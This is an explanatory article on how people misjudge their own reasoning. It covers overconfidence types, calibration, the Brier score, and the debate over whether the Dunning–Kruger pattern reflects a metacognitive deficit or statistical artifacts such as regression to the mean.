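# Why people often cannot tell when their own reasoning is weak: self-assessment, the Dunning–Kruger debate and calibration

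## What it means to judge one's own reasoning well

People judge how well they are reasoning. A student leaves an exam with some idea of how it went, and a doctor feels more or less sure of a diagnosis. Psychologists compare such judgments with what people get right, and the two often differ. The best-known explanation comes from the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning, who argued in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999) that people who do badly at a task overrate themselves because the skill they lack is also the one they would need to notice their mistakes. Researchers still dispute this, and some of the confusion comes from using one word, "overconfidence", for several different errors.

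### Three kinds of overconfidence

Suppose a student, Maria, takes a 20-question logic test. Before she learns her result, she guesses how many answers she got right, where she ranks in her class, and how likely each answer is to be correct. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, gave separate names to the errors she can make. *Overestimation* is thinking her score is higher than it is. *Overplacement* is thinking she ranks higher than she does. *Overprecision* is being too sure that her beliefs are accurate.

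Maria can make one of these errors while making the opposite of another. On a hard test, she might get 8 right and think she got 11, overestimating her score by three. If her classmates average 7 but she thinks they averaged 13, she also underplaces herself, because she believes she is two points behind their average when she is one point ahead of it.

On an easy test, the errors can reverse. Maria gets 18 right but guesses 16, so she underestimates her score. She also guesses that the class averaged 15, when it averaged 19. She therefore thinks she is one point above average when she is one point below, which is overplacement.

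Moore and Healy explain the reversal by what Maria knows, without assuming that she is vain one day and humble the next. Before either test, she expected everyone, herself included, to get about 14. Taking the test gives her some evidence about her own score, so she moves that guess part of the way towards the truth, down to 11 on the hard test and up to 16 on the easy one. She has much weaker evidence about her classmates, so her guess about them stays close to 14. She therefore places herself below them on the hard test and above them on the easy one.

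When a whole group overplaces itself, with most people rating themselves above the group's average, psychologists call this the better-than-average effect. Most of a class can score above the *mean* if a few very low scores drag it down, but most cannot score above the *median*, which is the score of the student in the middle.

Overprecision is being too sure that an estimate is accurate, whether the estimate is too high or too low. Suppose Maria says after the hard test that she is 90% sure her score lies between 10 and 12, but she scored 8. One miss proves little, since someone who is 90% sure should miss one time in ten. If she gives such ranges after many tests and her score falls outside them four times in ten, her ranges are too narrow. She could also be too sure that she did badly. Moore and Healy imagine 100 students who are each at least 90% sure they scored below 5 out of 10, when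 20 of them scored above 5. Those 20 students underrated themselves, and the group was still too certain.

Her confidence in single answers is harder to sort into these kinds. If she puts 80% on each of 20 answers, she has in effect predicted a score of 16. If she then scores lower, she has overestimated her score, but she has also been too sure of each answer, which is overprecision. Moore and Healy warn that the most common design in the field, which asks for confidence one question at a time, cannot separate the two. The example of overprecision above therefore used a range for the whole score.

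### Calibration and discrimination

A person's confidence in single answers can be accurate in two ways. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. If Maria is well calibrated, 80% of the answers she gives with 80% confidence are correct. *Discrimination* is how well her confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones, regardless of how confident she is on average. Researchers also call discrimination "resolution" or "metacognitive sensitivity".

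A person can judge her overall accuracy well but discriminate poorly between her right and wrong answers, or the reverse. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* (Pournaghdali, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who correctly thinks she got 75% of the items right but is mistaken about which ones. It contrasts her with someone who reports 100% confidence on every correct answer and 60% on every wrong one. That person's confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, but 60% is far too high for answers that are all wrong.

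Many studies use a shortcut and subtract average accuracy from average confidence. Hong, Son and Kim (2026), in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, call the result a bias index, with positive values meaning overconfidence. The shortcut is useful, but overconfidence on some answers can cancel out underconfidence on others. For example, someone might be right 60% of the time when she says she is 90% confident, and right 90% of the time when she says she is 60% confident. If she uses the two levels equally often, her average confidence and average accuracy are both 75%, so her index is zero even though she is less accurate when she is more confident.

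### The Brier score, worked through

The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), and lower is better. Suppose Maria then takes a longer test of 100 questions and uses only two levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% |
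| 60% | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| Average: 75% | 100 | 60 | 60% |

Each right answer at 90% costs her (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and each wrong one costs 0.81. At 60% a right answer costs 0.16 and a wrong one 0.36. The whole sum is

35 × 0.01 + 15 × 0.81 + 25 × 0.16 + 25 × 0.36 = 25.5,

and dividing by 100 gives a Brier score of 0.255.

By itself that number does not show what Maria is doing wrong. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, set out a standard way of splitting it:

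Brier score = base uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

0.255 = 0.240 + 0.025 − 0.010

Base uncertainty depends only on how often she is right. It is the share of right answers times the share of wrong ones, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.240. She would get the same score by saying "60%" to every question, which she could do knowing only her overall success rate.

Calibration error measures how far her stated percentages differ from her results. At the 90% level the gap is 0.20, which squares to 0.04. At the 60% level it is 0.10, which squares to 0.01. She used each level for half her answers, so her calibration error is the average, 0.025. She could remove this part of her score without learning any logic, by saying 70% wherever she now says 90% and 50% wherever she now says 60%. Her score would then fall to 0.230.

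Discrimination measures how far her success rate at each confidence level differs from her overall rate. She is right 70% of the time at one level and 50% at the other, each 0.10 away from 60%, so the average squared difference is 0.010. The formula subtracts this value to credit her for being right more often when she is more confident. But her confidence separates right answers from wrong ones only weakly. If it separated them perfectly, her discrimination would be 0.240, which would cancel the base uncertainty completely.

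Maria has a little real insight, but overstating it hurts her score more than the insight helps it. She would have done better to say "60%" all hundred times, for a score of 0.240, or even "50%", for 0.250.

A case from Fleming and Lau shows the opposite pattern. A person is 90% confident in every answer she gets right and 80% confident in every answer she gets wrong, and she is right 60% of the time. Her Brier score is 0.262, slightly worse than Maria's. Yet by the formula her discrimination is perfect, because anyone who knew her habits could identify every error from her stated confidence. She has excellent insight into her errors but uses the confidence scale badly, so she needs quite different help from someone who cannot recognize their own errors.

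*Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* (2025) uses another, simple measure of discrimination, which is average confidence when right minus average confidence when wrong. For Maria that is 77.5% minus 71.25%, or about 6 points. This measure depends on how widely she spreads her percentages as well as how well she sorts her answers, so it may not agree with the Brier formula.

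### Judging an answer and judging an ability

All of these measures concern *metacognition*, which means judging and controlling one's own thinking, including judging whether an answer is right. People act on these judgments, so a student who wrongly believes she knows the material stops studying and may fail an exam she could have passed.

Katyal and Fleming (2024), in *The future of metacognition research*, distinguish "local" judgments, about one answer, from "global" ones, about performance over a longer stretch or about an ability in general. The two kinds influence each other. A student's confidence in one exam answer affects her estimate of the whole exam, which affects her view of her academic talent. But the two kinds draw on different evidence. When Maria judges a single answer, she can use how easily it came to her or how unclear the question seemed. When she judges whether she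 is "good at logic", she may also draw on past successes, how other people seem to manage, and her mood. She could therefore judge single answers accurately and still have an outdated opinion of her ability.

The difference also limits what a study can find. If Maria rates her logical ability at 8 out of 10 and then does badly on a test, there are at least two explanations. She may not notice her errors, or she may dislike giving herself low marks. Fleming and Lau point out that researchers cannot distinguish these using a single overall rating. They need many answers, with a confidence judgment for each, as in the worked example.

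### The Dunning–Kruger pattern and its explanation

The phrase "Dunning–Kruger effect" covers two claims. The first is that low scorers overestimate their scores or rank far more than high scorers do, an observation that may be called the Dunning–Kruger pattern. The second is about the cause. Kruger and Dunning wrote that unskilled people bear a "dual burden", because the incompetence that leads them into errors also "robs them of the ability to realize it."

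Kruger and Dunning use grammar as an example. A person needs to know the rules both to write a grammatical sentence and to check whether a sentence is grammatical, so someone who doesn't know the rules will make mistakes and not notice them. Kruger and Dunning did not extend the argument to every task. A golfer can know exactly how to hit the ball and still hit it badly, and the failure is easy to see. The argument also doesn't cover tasks that people have no idea how to begin, such as translating Slovenian proverbs. It applies where knowing how to do something is nearly the same as being able to do it, as in logical reasoning.

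The pattern can be real even if this explanation is false. If every student in a class guesses that she got 14 out of 20, those who got 6 overestimate by eight points and those who got 18 underestimate by four. Yet the weak students have no less insight than the strong ones, because nobody's guess contains any information about her own score. The strong students are closer to the truth only because the shared guess happens to be nearer to their scores. Regression to the mean, the tendency of people picked for an extreme result on one measure to be less extreme on another, can produce a similar pattern in real data, and Katyal and Fleming accept that the pattern can arise without any metacognitive deficit. In *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues (2026) make the related point, about trainee surgeons, that researchers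 cannot isolate a metacognitive cause when they use the same score to form the groups and to measure each group's error.

*Skill and self-knowledge* (2022) considers the intermediate possibility that unskilled people may have less insight into their performance, but that this isn't what inflates their estimates. The dual-burden explanation would then be right about the lack of insight but wrong in its best-known claim, that this lack causes the inflated estimates.

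We should expect poor performers to have somewhat less insight into which of their answers are right. As Fleming and Lau observe, a person who guesses at random cannot tell her right answers from her wrong ones, because she got the right ones by luck. The harder question is whether poor reasoners recognize even fewer of their errors than we would expect from their low scores alone.

### The curve that Kruger and Dunning never drew

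Many people know the Dunning–Kruger effect from a drawing in which confidence shoots up to a peak labelled "Mount Stupid" as a beginner learns a little, plunges into a "Valley of Despair", and climbs slowly again with expertise. The drawing shows neither the effect's pattern nor its explanation. In *Fake Graph* (2020), a university English teacher admits to having sketched this curve on whiteboards for years to encourage struggling students. While looking for a clean copy, the teacher noticed that one version had "No nothing" instead of "Know nothing", began to wonder what the axes measured, and looked up the original article.

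Each chart in Kruger and Dunning's 1999 paper has four points, one for each quarter of the students, grouped by their score on a single test. The vertical axis shows percentile rank, the percentage of other students whom a student outscores or thinks she outscores. Kruger and Dunning did not follow anyone from beginner to expert, so their charts cannot show a curve of confidence rising and falling as people learn.

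The charts also show that low scorers generally rated themselves below where high scorers rated themselves. On the three tests for which Kruger and Dunning asked students to guess the rank of their test score, the bottom quarter's average guesses were the 62nd, 61st and 53rd percentiles, while the top quarter's were the 68th, 70th and 79th. The low scorers' guesses were much further from the truth. The closest thing to an exception came on the first of these tests, when students guessed how many of the 20 questions they had answered correctly. The bottom quarter's average guess was 14.2 and the top quarter's was 14.0.

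Yarkoni made this correction in a 2010 blog post, *what the Dunning-Kruger effect is and isn't*. A commenter whom Yarkoni addressed as "Dr. Dunning" agreed that poor performers "are not more confident than high performers."

In some settings, overconfidence may still surge early in learning. Hong and colleagues cite work suggesting that, in diagnosis, people with a little knowledge can be more overconfident than people with none, perhaps because a little knowledge is enough to build a plausible story. This claim is about what happens as people learn, and it needs its own evidence.

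## Tests followed by self-estimates

Kruger and Dunning gave students a test and then asked them how they had done. Other researchers have since used the same design with exams, debates, clinical skills and card games. The design shows how much low scorers overrate themselves, but it gives much weaker evidence about why they do.

### Where checking takes the same knowledge as answering

According to the dual-burden explanation, a person chooses the answer that seems most reasonable to her. If her knowledge is faulty, a wrong answer still looks right when she checks it, so she counts it as correct and overestimates her total.

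Grammar works this way, but not every subject does. A student who solves an equation for x can check her answer by putting it back into the equation, which is easier than solving it. Physical skills are another exception. Besides golf, Kruger and Dunning mentioned basketball coaches who could never dunk, and art appraisers who judge fine calligraphy but know they couldn't produce it.

The explanation also fails when a person has no answer that seems reasonable, as with the Slovenian proverbs. Kruger and Dunning wrote that on such tasks people tend, if anything, to rate themselves below their peers. The explanation therefore applies to people who know enough to come up with an answer but not enough to get it right.

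Even then, people who fail to notice their errors won't necessarily overestimate their scores. A student who can't tell whether her answers are right could remember that she usually does badly on logic tests and guess a low score. Kruger and Dunning assumed that she would trust her answers because she chose each one as the best she could find. That is plausible, but it is a separate assumption, since a student can pick the best of five options and still feel that she is guessing.

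*The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Dunning, 2011) describes a nursing study that supports the step in the argument about checking one's own work. Watts, Rush and Wright (2009) had first-year students dress a wound and then watch a video of their work alongside an instructor. The students noticed about three mistakes that could have contaminated the wound, while the instructors noticed more than six. The students noticed mistakes only where they knew the rule, catching 92% of the errors with gloves but 15% of those with swabs.

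Skilled people also fail to notice some of their own errors. Deanna Caputo and Dunning gave people Boggle, a puzzle in which players look for words in a grid of letters. Players can easily check the words they find, but they don't know which ones they have missed. Some grids contained many more words than others, yet players took no account of how many they had missed until the researchers told them the number. Good players are as unaware of their missed words as bad players, but they miss fewer, so ignoring them distorts their self-ratings less. Low scorers could therefore overrate themselves the most even if everyone had the same insight.

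### The 1999 tests of humour, logic and grammar

In their first study, Kruger and Dunning asked 65 Cornell students to rate 30 jokes, and scored each student by how closely their ratings matched those of professional comedians. The bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but put their ability to recognize what is funny at the 58th. Humour is partly a matter of taste, however, and the researchers excluded one of the eight comedians because that comedian's ratings were so unlike the others'.

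They therefore moved on to questions with definite answers. In the second study, 45 students answered 20 logic questions from a guide to the Law School Admission Test. In the third, 84 students answered 20 grammar questions. Both groups then guessed how many they had got right and what percentile their score would fall in.

| Group | Actual score (of 20) | Guessed score | Actual percentile | Guessed percentile |
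|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, bottom quarter | 9.6 | 14.2 | 12 | 62 |
| Logic, top quarter | 16.9 | 14.0 | 86 | 68 |
| Grammar, bottom quarter | 9.2 | 12.9 | 10 | 61 |
| Grammar, top quarter | 16.4 | 16.9 | 89 | 70 |

On the logic test, the strongest and weakest students scored more than seven questions apart, yet both groups guessed that they had answered about 14 correctly. The class's average guess of 13.3 was close to its true average of 12.9 because the weak students' overestimates and the strong students' underestimates nearly cancelled out. Students' self-ratings correlated so weakly with their scores (0.05 to 0.19) that, in a class of 45, the correlations could have been due to chance.

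The dual-burden explanation predicts a slightly different result from this. If strong students can recognize their right answers but weak students can't recognize their wrong ones, the strong should guess their scores about right, the weak should guess too high, and the class's average guess should therefore be too high. The grammar test came closer to this prediction. The top quarter guessed their score to within about half a question, the bottom quarter overestimated by almost four, and the class guessed 15.2 on average when the true average was 13.3. Guesses also correlated much more strongly with scores, at 0.54. The logic test had only 11 students in its bottom quarter and 13 in its top one, so some of the difference between the two tests may be due to chance.

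Kruger and Dunning argued that the top students judged their own performance correctly but ranked themselves too low because they overrated their classmates. A student who finds a test easy assumes that everyone else did too. This explanation fits the grammar results, where the top quarter estimated their scores accurately but ranked themselves 19 percentile points too low. It fits the logic results less well, because the top quarter also underestimated their scores on that test.

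The 1999 paper also acknowledges that regression to the mean "virtually guarantees" some overestimation by the lowest scorers. Its main evidence about causes comes from two further experiments. In one, students graded other people's tests, and in the other, they learned how to solve the problems.

### Exams, debates and clinical training

Critics soon argued that chance and general optimism could produce the whole pattern. Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, including Kruger and Dunning, replied with five new studies in *Why the unskilled are unaware* (2008).

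In one study, 124 psychology students estimated their scores on a 40-point exam before they left the room. The bottom quarter averaged 22.2 points and guessed 30.4. They placed themselves at the 61st percentile, when they were at the 15th. The top quarter averaged 34.8 and guessed 32.9.

Exam scores depend partly on luck, so the bottom quarter will include some students who simply had a bad day. Ehrlinger and colleagues tried to correct for this with the students' scores on a second exam, five weeks later. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.50. The researchers took this as the exam's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences in skill, and applied a standard formula:

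corrected slope = observed slope ÷ reliability

The slope is how much students' guesses rise for each extra point they score. It would be 1 if guesses kept pace with scores. The averages for the top and bottom quarters give a slope of only about 0.2, which the correction raises to about 0.4 by dividing it by 0.50. Because this is still well below 1, the correction did little for the weak students, whose overestimate fell from 8.4 points to 7.2. It removed most of the strong students' underestimate, which fell from 1.7 points to 0.2.

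The correction adjusts for luck but not for optimism shared across the class. The class as a whole overestimated its scores by about 3.5 points on average, which makes up roughly half of the weak students' remaining error.

Ehrlinger and colleagues also studied debaters at a college tournament where the organizers kept the results secret until six rounds were over. After each round, debaters guessed whether they had won and what score the judge had given them. The bottom quarter thought they had won 59% of their debates but had won 22%. The top quarter also overestimated their wins, guessing 95% when they had won 77%, although they guessed the judges' scores almost exactly. The weak debaters had some idea of how they compared, since they claimed far fewer wins than the strong ones did. Correcting for unreliability in the judges' scores changed almost nothing, because the scores were already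 quite reliable (0.85).

Edwards and colleagues (2003) found a similar gap among medical trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology. Dunning reports that those who earned a D+ expected a B+, while those who earned an A underestimated themselves only slightly. He discussed these results again in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin*, where he said they came from 1,100 trainees.

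### Wrong about themselves or wrong about others?

A student can overrate her rank because she overestimates her own score or underestimates everyone else's. Ehrlinger and colleagues separated these errors using the psychology exam and three of the 1999 tests, where students had also guessed the average score. They first worked out how students combined the two score guesses to estimate their rank. A student's estimated rank rose by about 1 percentile point for each extra percentage point she thought she had scored, and fell by about 0.56 for each extra point she thought the average student had scored.

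The researchers then replaced one guess at a time with the true figure. If bottom-quarter students had known their own scores, they would have placed themselves at the 28th percentile instead of the 58th. Their true position was the 13th. If they had known the class average instead, they would have placed themselves even higher, at the 63rd, because they had also overrated their classmates.

So the weak students mainly misjudged their own scores, as the dual-burden explanation predicts. But they would have made the same mistake if they had ignored their answers and guessed a typical score, which means the calculation doesn't show why they were wrong.

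In the same data, bottom-quarter students guessed on average, on all four tests, that they had scored slightly below the average student (66% against 70% overall), yet they placed themselves above the middle of the class. They seem to have answered the question about rank partly from a general belief that they were above average, which makes guesses about scores the better evidence. Sources differ slightly on the top quarter's score on the 1999 logic test. Ehrlinger and colleagues give 15.9 right answers, not 16.9, which would cut that group's underestimate from 2.9 questions to 1.9.

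### Paying people to be accurate

Weak performers may know how badly they did but not want to admit it. If so, they should give lower estimates when rewarded for accuracy.

Ehrlinger and colleagues gave 57 students a 20-question logic test. Before asking for estimates, they offered some students $100 for guessing their score exactly and a smaller prize for coming within 5%. Nobody won the $100, and two students won the smaller prize. On average, the bottom quarter guessed they had 12 right when they had about 8, and the offer of money made no clear difference.

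At a shooting competition, the same researchers gave a ten-question test of gun knowledge and safety to 46 people, who had an average of 34 years' experience with firearms. Some could earn an extra $10 if their average confidence in their answers came within 5% of their score. The money did not make their self-estimates more accurate, and the weakest scorers became, if anything, more overconfident. In another study, 42 students took a logic test, and some expected to defend their answers to a professor afterwards. Those students judged their performance no more accurately than the others and were somewhat more confident.

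These studies were small. The $100 experiment had only 16 students in its bottom quarter, and only some of them were offered the money, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, the results count against the idea that weak performers are merely boasting. They don't show that weak performers are unusually bad at noticing their errors, because money can't improve the estimates of anyone who lacks better information.

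### Bets and forecasts

People can also show what they believe by risking something on it. *Know Thyself* (Ferraro, 2010) reports field experiments on competence and self-awareness, and Dunning describes one in which students could insure their final exam before taking it. One policy took 10 exam points and gave back 20 if the student finished in the bottom half of the class. The other took 4 points and gave back 8 if the student finished between the 50th and 75th percentiles.

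Each policy paid out twice its price, so a student would profit on average only if her chance of collecting was better than even. Half the class would finish in the bottom half but only a quarter between the 50th and 75th percentiles, so a student with no idea of her rank could expect to break even on the bottom-half policy and lose on the other. Yet twice as many students bought the policy for the 50th to 75th percentiles, and more than 80% of these buyers finished below the 50th. Each buyer who did so lost 4 points but would have gained 10 with the bottom-half policy.

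Ferraro interprets such results as a sign that competence and self-awareness go together, but people's choices may not reveal their beliefs exactly. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* gives the example of someone who thinks she has a 60% chance of finishing in the top half on a task. She may prefer betting on herself to taking a bet with a 70% chance of paying the same prize, because she likes having control over the outcome. A researcher who looked only at the money would conclude that she rated her chances above 70%. Some students may likewise have disliked a policy that paid out only if they did badly.

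Park and Santos-Pinto (2010), in *Overconfidence in Tournaments*, asked poker and chess players to forecast where they would finish before play began, and paid them according to the accuracy of their forecasts. Both groups expected to finish higher than they did. The poker players' forecasts were otherwise no better than random guesses. Chess players had some idea of where they would finish, and the stronger players forecast better than the weaker ones. Luck matters less in chess, and chess players usually know more about their opponents, so they have more to base a forecast on.

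Forecasts made before play test something slightly different from the dual-burden explanation, because the player has no answers to check yet. She can be wrong simply because she hopes to do better than usual. *Unskilled and optimistic* (2013) describes competitive bridge players who knew how their skill compared with others' and remembered their past results without bias. They still made overconfident predictions about their next session, so ignorance of their own record can't explain the error. Heck and colleagues (2025), cited in the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?*, found that tournament chess players also remained overconfident despite years of precise public feedback.

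### How closely self-ratings follow performance

The Dunning–Kruger pattern concerns how far people at different levels of skill misjudge their own performance. A more general question is whether people who rate themselves higher perform better. In *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, Zell and Krizan (2014) combined 22 meta-analyses, each pooling many studies of one kind of ability. The average correlation between self-ratings and performance was 0.29.

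If you chose two people at random and bet that the one with the higher self-rating would perform better, a correlation of 0.29 would let you win about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This assumes that ratings and performance both follow bell curves. The weakest correlation in the synthesis was 0.09, for nonverbal skills such as reading other people's expressions, where you would win 53% of the time. The strongest was 0.63, for competence in a foreign language, where you would win 72% of the time.

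Zell and Krizan suggest that feedback accounts for much of this range. Language learners constantly find out whether others understand them, while people trying to spot a lie seldom learn whether they were right. Self-ratings correlated more strongly with performance for specific skills (0.28) than for broad ones (0.18), and for simple tasks (0.32) than for complex ones (0.20). The researchers did not test these differences statistically, and some rest on only two meta-analyses.

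It made little difference whether people rated themselves before the task (0.27) or after it (0.29). This is surprising, because someone who has just taken a test should know more about how she did. Zell and Krizan cite evidence that people who think poorly of their ability find the same test harder than others do, even when they score just as well. People may therefore judge their performance partly by their existing opinion of their ability. If so, low scorers could overestimate their results because they already thought too highly of their ability, even if they were no worse than others at spotting errors.

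The synthesis covers more than 330,000 people, according to Iowa State University (2014), where Krizan worked, though some of them may appear in more than one meta-analysis. Even with a sample this large, a correlation shows only whether higher self-ratings go with better performance. It would be the same if everyone had rated themselves two points lower, so it can't show whether people overrate or underrate themselves.

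### Using one score to sort people and to measure their errors

In studies that compare the top and bottom quarters, luck on the test can also look like poor self-assessment. Suppose Maria and her classmate Tom are equally good at logic. Each would usually get 12 questions out of 20 right, and each guesses 12. Today Maria is unlucky and gets 9, while Tom is lucky and gets 15. A researcher who sorts students by score puts Maria among the low scorers and records that she overestimated by three. Tom goes among the high scorers, with an underestimate of three. Maria now looks "unskilled and unaware", even though her skill and her guess were the same as Tom's.

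This happens because the researcher uses the same score to group students and to measure how far off their guesses are. Bad luck lowers a student's score, which makes her more likely to end up in the bottom group and also widens the gap between her guess and her score. The two effects always go in the same direction, so they don't average out, even in a very large sample.

A researcher can avoid the problem by sorting students by their scores on one test and measuring the errors in their self-estimates on another. Ehrlinger and colleagues had scores and self-estimates from two exams, but they used the second exam only to estimate reliability.

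Even with luck removed, the cause of the pattern would remain unclear. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) show in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect* that people's prior beliefs about their ability could produce it even if everyone were equally good at spotting errors. If Maria scores 9 and guesses 14, we can't tell from those numbers whether she mistook five wrong answers for right ones or felt unsure about most of her answers and guessed the score she had expected before the test.

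## How the same pattern can arise from chance, optimism and the limits of a scale

Maria and Tom were equally good at logic and at judging themselves, but bad luck on one test made her look unaware, while good luck made him look modest. If a whole class is also somewhat optimistic, such luck can produce a chart much like the 1999 ones. Critics of the dual-burden explanation have found several other ways to produce such a chart, none of which requires weak students to be worse than strong ones at noticing their mistakes.

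### A class in which everyone has the same insight

A hypothetical large class takes a 20-point test. A student's skill is the score she would average over many such tests. Skill in this class averages 10 points with a standard deviation of 3, so about two-thirds of the students have a skill between 7 and 13. Luck on the day raises or lowers each student's score, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Every student knows her own skill but is a little optimistic, so she guesses that she scored 2 points above it.

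A researcher sees only scores and guesses, so we need to work out how skilled the students with a given score tend to be. The variance, or squared standard deviation, is 9 for skill and 4 for luck, which makes 13 for scores. The test's reliability is therefore 9/13, or about 0.69. If skill and luck both follow bell curves, then

expected skill = 10 + 9/13 × (score − 10).

A student who scores 4 is 6 points below the class average. On average, about 4.15 of those points reflect lower skill and the other 1.85 reflect bad luck, so her expected skill is 5.85. She guesses 7.85 and overestimates her score by 3.85.

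| Score | Expected skill | Guess | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.85 | 7.85 | 3.85 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 12.00 | 2.00 |
| 16 | 14.15 | 16.15 | 0.15 |

Every student in this imaginary class misjudges her own skill by the same two points. But if the researcher sorts the class into quarters, the bottom quarter overestimates by about 3.4 points on average and the top quarter by about 0.6, close to the errors of 3.7 and 0.5 in the 1999 grammar test.

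Feld, Sauermann and De Grip (2017), in *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence*, give a general formula for the distortion:

distortion = −(1 + β) × (variance of luck ÷ variance of scores)

Here β is the true change in overconfidence with each extra point of skill. In the imaginary class β is zero, so the distortion is −4/13. The researcher will find that overestimation falls by about 0.31 points with each extra point on the test, even though skill and overconfidence are unrelated.

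The example depends on students not noticing their luck. Someone leaving an exam may know that three of her answers were lucky guesses and allow for it. If all the students knew exactly how lucky they had been, they would all overestimate their scores by the same two points. Feld and colleagues accept that the distortion can be smaller when researchers ask for estimates after the test, but it doesn't vanish unless students know about all of their luck.

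Luck of this size also can't explain the 1999 logic test, where the weakest and strongest students made almost the same guess. In the imaginary class, guesses still rise by 0.69 points for each extra point scored. They would be as flat as those on the logic test only if students knew little about how well they did.

### Guesses that stay too close to the average

Ackerman, Beier and Bowen (2002) used a simulation to show that when people know little about their own performance, low scorers overrate themselves and high scorers underrate themselves. They gave 500 imaginary people random scores for knowledge and self-rated knowledge, with a correlation of only 0.19 between the two. The bottom quarter in knowledge averaged 1.22 standard deviations below the mean in knowledge but only 0.21 below in self-rating. The top quarter averaged 1.36 above in knowledge but only 0.27 above in self-rating.

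Replication Index's *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Explained*, which describes this simulation, stresses that the simulation does not depend on an unreliable test. A score of 60% accurately records how many questions a student got right, however lucky she was. Regression to the mean can still appear if students' guesses about their scores are only loosely related to their actual scores. The essay concludes that the pattern is a "statistical necessity" whenever people are unsure of their performance.

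That conclusion goes too far. Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Study Report*, simulated 1,000 people whose skill had a standard deviation of 15 and was measured by a test with no error. Their estimates of their own skill had random errors with a standard deviation of 30, so many were badly wrong. The pattern still did not appear, because the overestimates and underestimates cancelled out at every level of skill.

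A formula from Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, explains why the two simulations differ:

slope = correlation × (spread of guesses ÷ spread of scores)

Ackerman and colleagues gave guesses and scores the same spread, so the slope equalled the correlation, 0.19. In Greenberg and Cobeta's simulation the correlation was about 0.45, but the slope was 1 because the guesses were spread more than twice as widely as the scores. Uncertainty alone therefore isn't enough to produce the pattern, and people's guesses must also be closer to some common value than their scores are.

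People have a good reason to guess this way because, as in Moore and Healy's account, someone with limited evidence about her ability does best to move her estimate only part of the way from the average towards the truth. Greenberg and Cobeta call the result the "Closer-To-The-Average Effect". They treat it as a real feature of how people judge themselves, but one that could arise even if everyone were rational.

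Greenberg and Cobeta's data look much like the 1999 charts. They gave intelligence tasks to 1,817 people in the United States and asked how many of 100 similar people each would outscore. The average answer was 63 in the bottom quarter and 70 in the top quarter. They reproduced the trend with simulated people who guessed between their own ability and the average, then added six IQ points out of optimism.

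### Krueger and Mueller's two-part explanation

Joachim Krueger (not the Justin Kruger of the 1999 paper) and Ross Mueller made the first well-known version of this argument in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002). Regression to the mean alone would make the bottom quarter overestimate its rank by as much as the top quarter underestimated its own. In the 1999 results the bottom quarter's error was larger, so Krueger and Mueller added the better-than-average effect. If everyone rates themselves somewhat too highly, the weak students' overestimates grow and the strong students' underestimates shrink.

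In their replication, the errors were no longer lopsided after they statistically removed either regression or the better-than-average effect. They also tested several possible measures of metacognitive skill, and none accounted for the errors. High performers even did worse in one respect, because they were more likely to ignore their own guesses about how other people had done when estimating their rank.

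Kruger and Dunning replied in the same journal that unreliable tests could contribute to the pattern but could not fully explain it. They also objected that Krueger and Mueller's own tests were unreliable. Feld and colleagues report that the scores used to measure skill and those used to measure overestimation correlated at only 0.17 for the hard test and 0.56 for the easy one.

A researcher who sorts people by a very noisy test gets a "bottom quarter" that is close to a random quarter of the class. With a correlation of 0.17, a real link between low skill and overconfidence would shrink to about a sixth of its size. Krueger and Mueller could easily have missed a link that small, so their failure to find one on the hard test is weak evidence that none exists.

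Replication Index argues that Kruger and Dunning answered only half of the criticism, because they dealt with unreliable tests but not with the loose relation between people's guesses and their scores. Dunning took up the second point in 2011, arguing that calling the pattern regression was "merely relabeling" it and left unexplained why people's perceptions followed their performance so poorly.

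He is right that this needs explaining. But the cause could affect all students equally, for instance if the test gave them few clues about how they were doing. The dual-burden explanation is a stronger claim, that weak students have less insight than strong ones, and a loose overall relationship between guesses and scores is not evidence for it.

Krajč and Ortmann (2007), in *Are the Unskilled Really That Unaware?*, raise a similar objection to the other half of Krueger and Mueller's account, the better-than-average effect. They say the effect itself needs explaining, so it can't serve as an explanation. This is a fair objection if the aim is a complete theory of self-assessment. For the narrower question of whether the unskilled have a special deficit, it matters only that the optimism is about the same at every level of skill.

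### Hard tests make the best performers look unaware

If shared optimism makes the top quarter look accurate, shared pessimism should do the same for the bottom quarter. Suppose the students in the first example have the same insight as before, but find a test so hard that each one guesses her skill *minus* 2. On average, a student who scores 4 now guesses 3.85, which is almost exactly right, while a student who scores 16 guesses 12.15, which is 3.85 too low.

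Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006) found a reversal of this kind in real students. In the first of three studies, they gave students either 20 easy or 20 hard questions about the University of Chicago, then asked them to estimate their score, their rank and the difficulty of the quiz. According to Krajč and Ortmann, the easy quiz reproduced the 1999 results. On the hard quiz, both weak and strong students gave lower estimates, and the weak students were as accurate as the strong ones about their rank and more accurate about their score.

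Burson and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten sets of questions across five topics, and with a puzzle in which students made short words from a ten-letter one. The best performers generally judged their own rank more accurately on easier tasks, and the worst performers did so on harder ones. The researchers proposed a "noise-plus-bias" model, in which everyone's estimate of their own rank has similar random error and the difficulty of the task raises or lowers all the estimates together.

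A hard quiz is hard for everyone, but its difficulty still affects people's estimates of their *rank*. Moore and Small (2007), in *Error and Bias in Comparative Judgment*, attribute this, as Moore and Healy do, to people knowing more about their own performance than about other people's.

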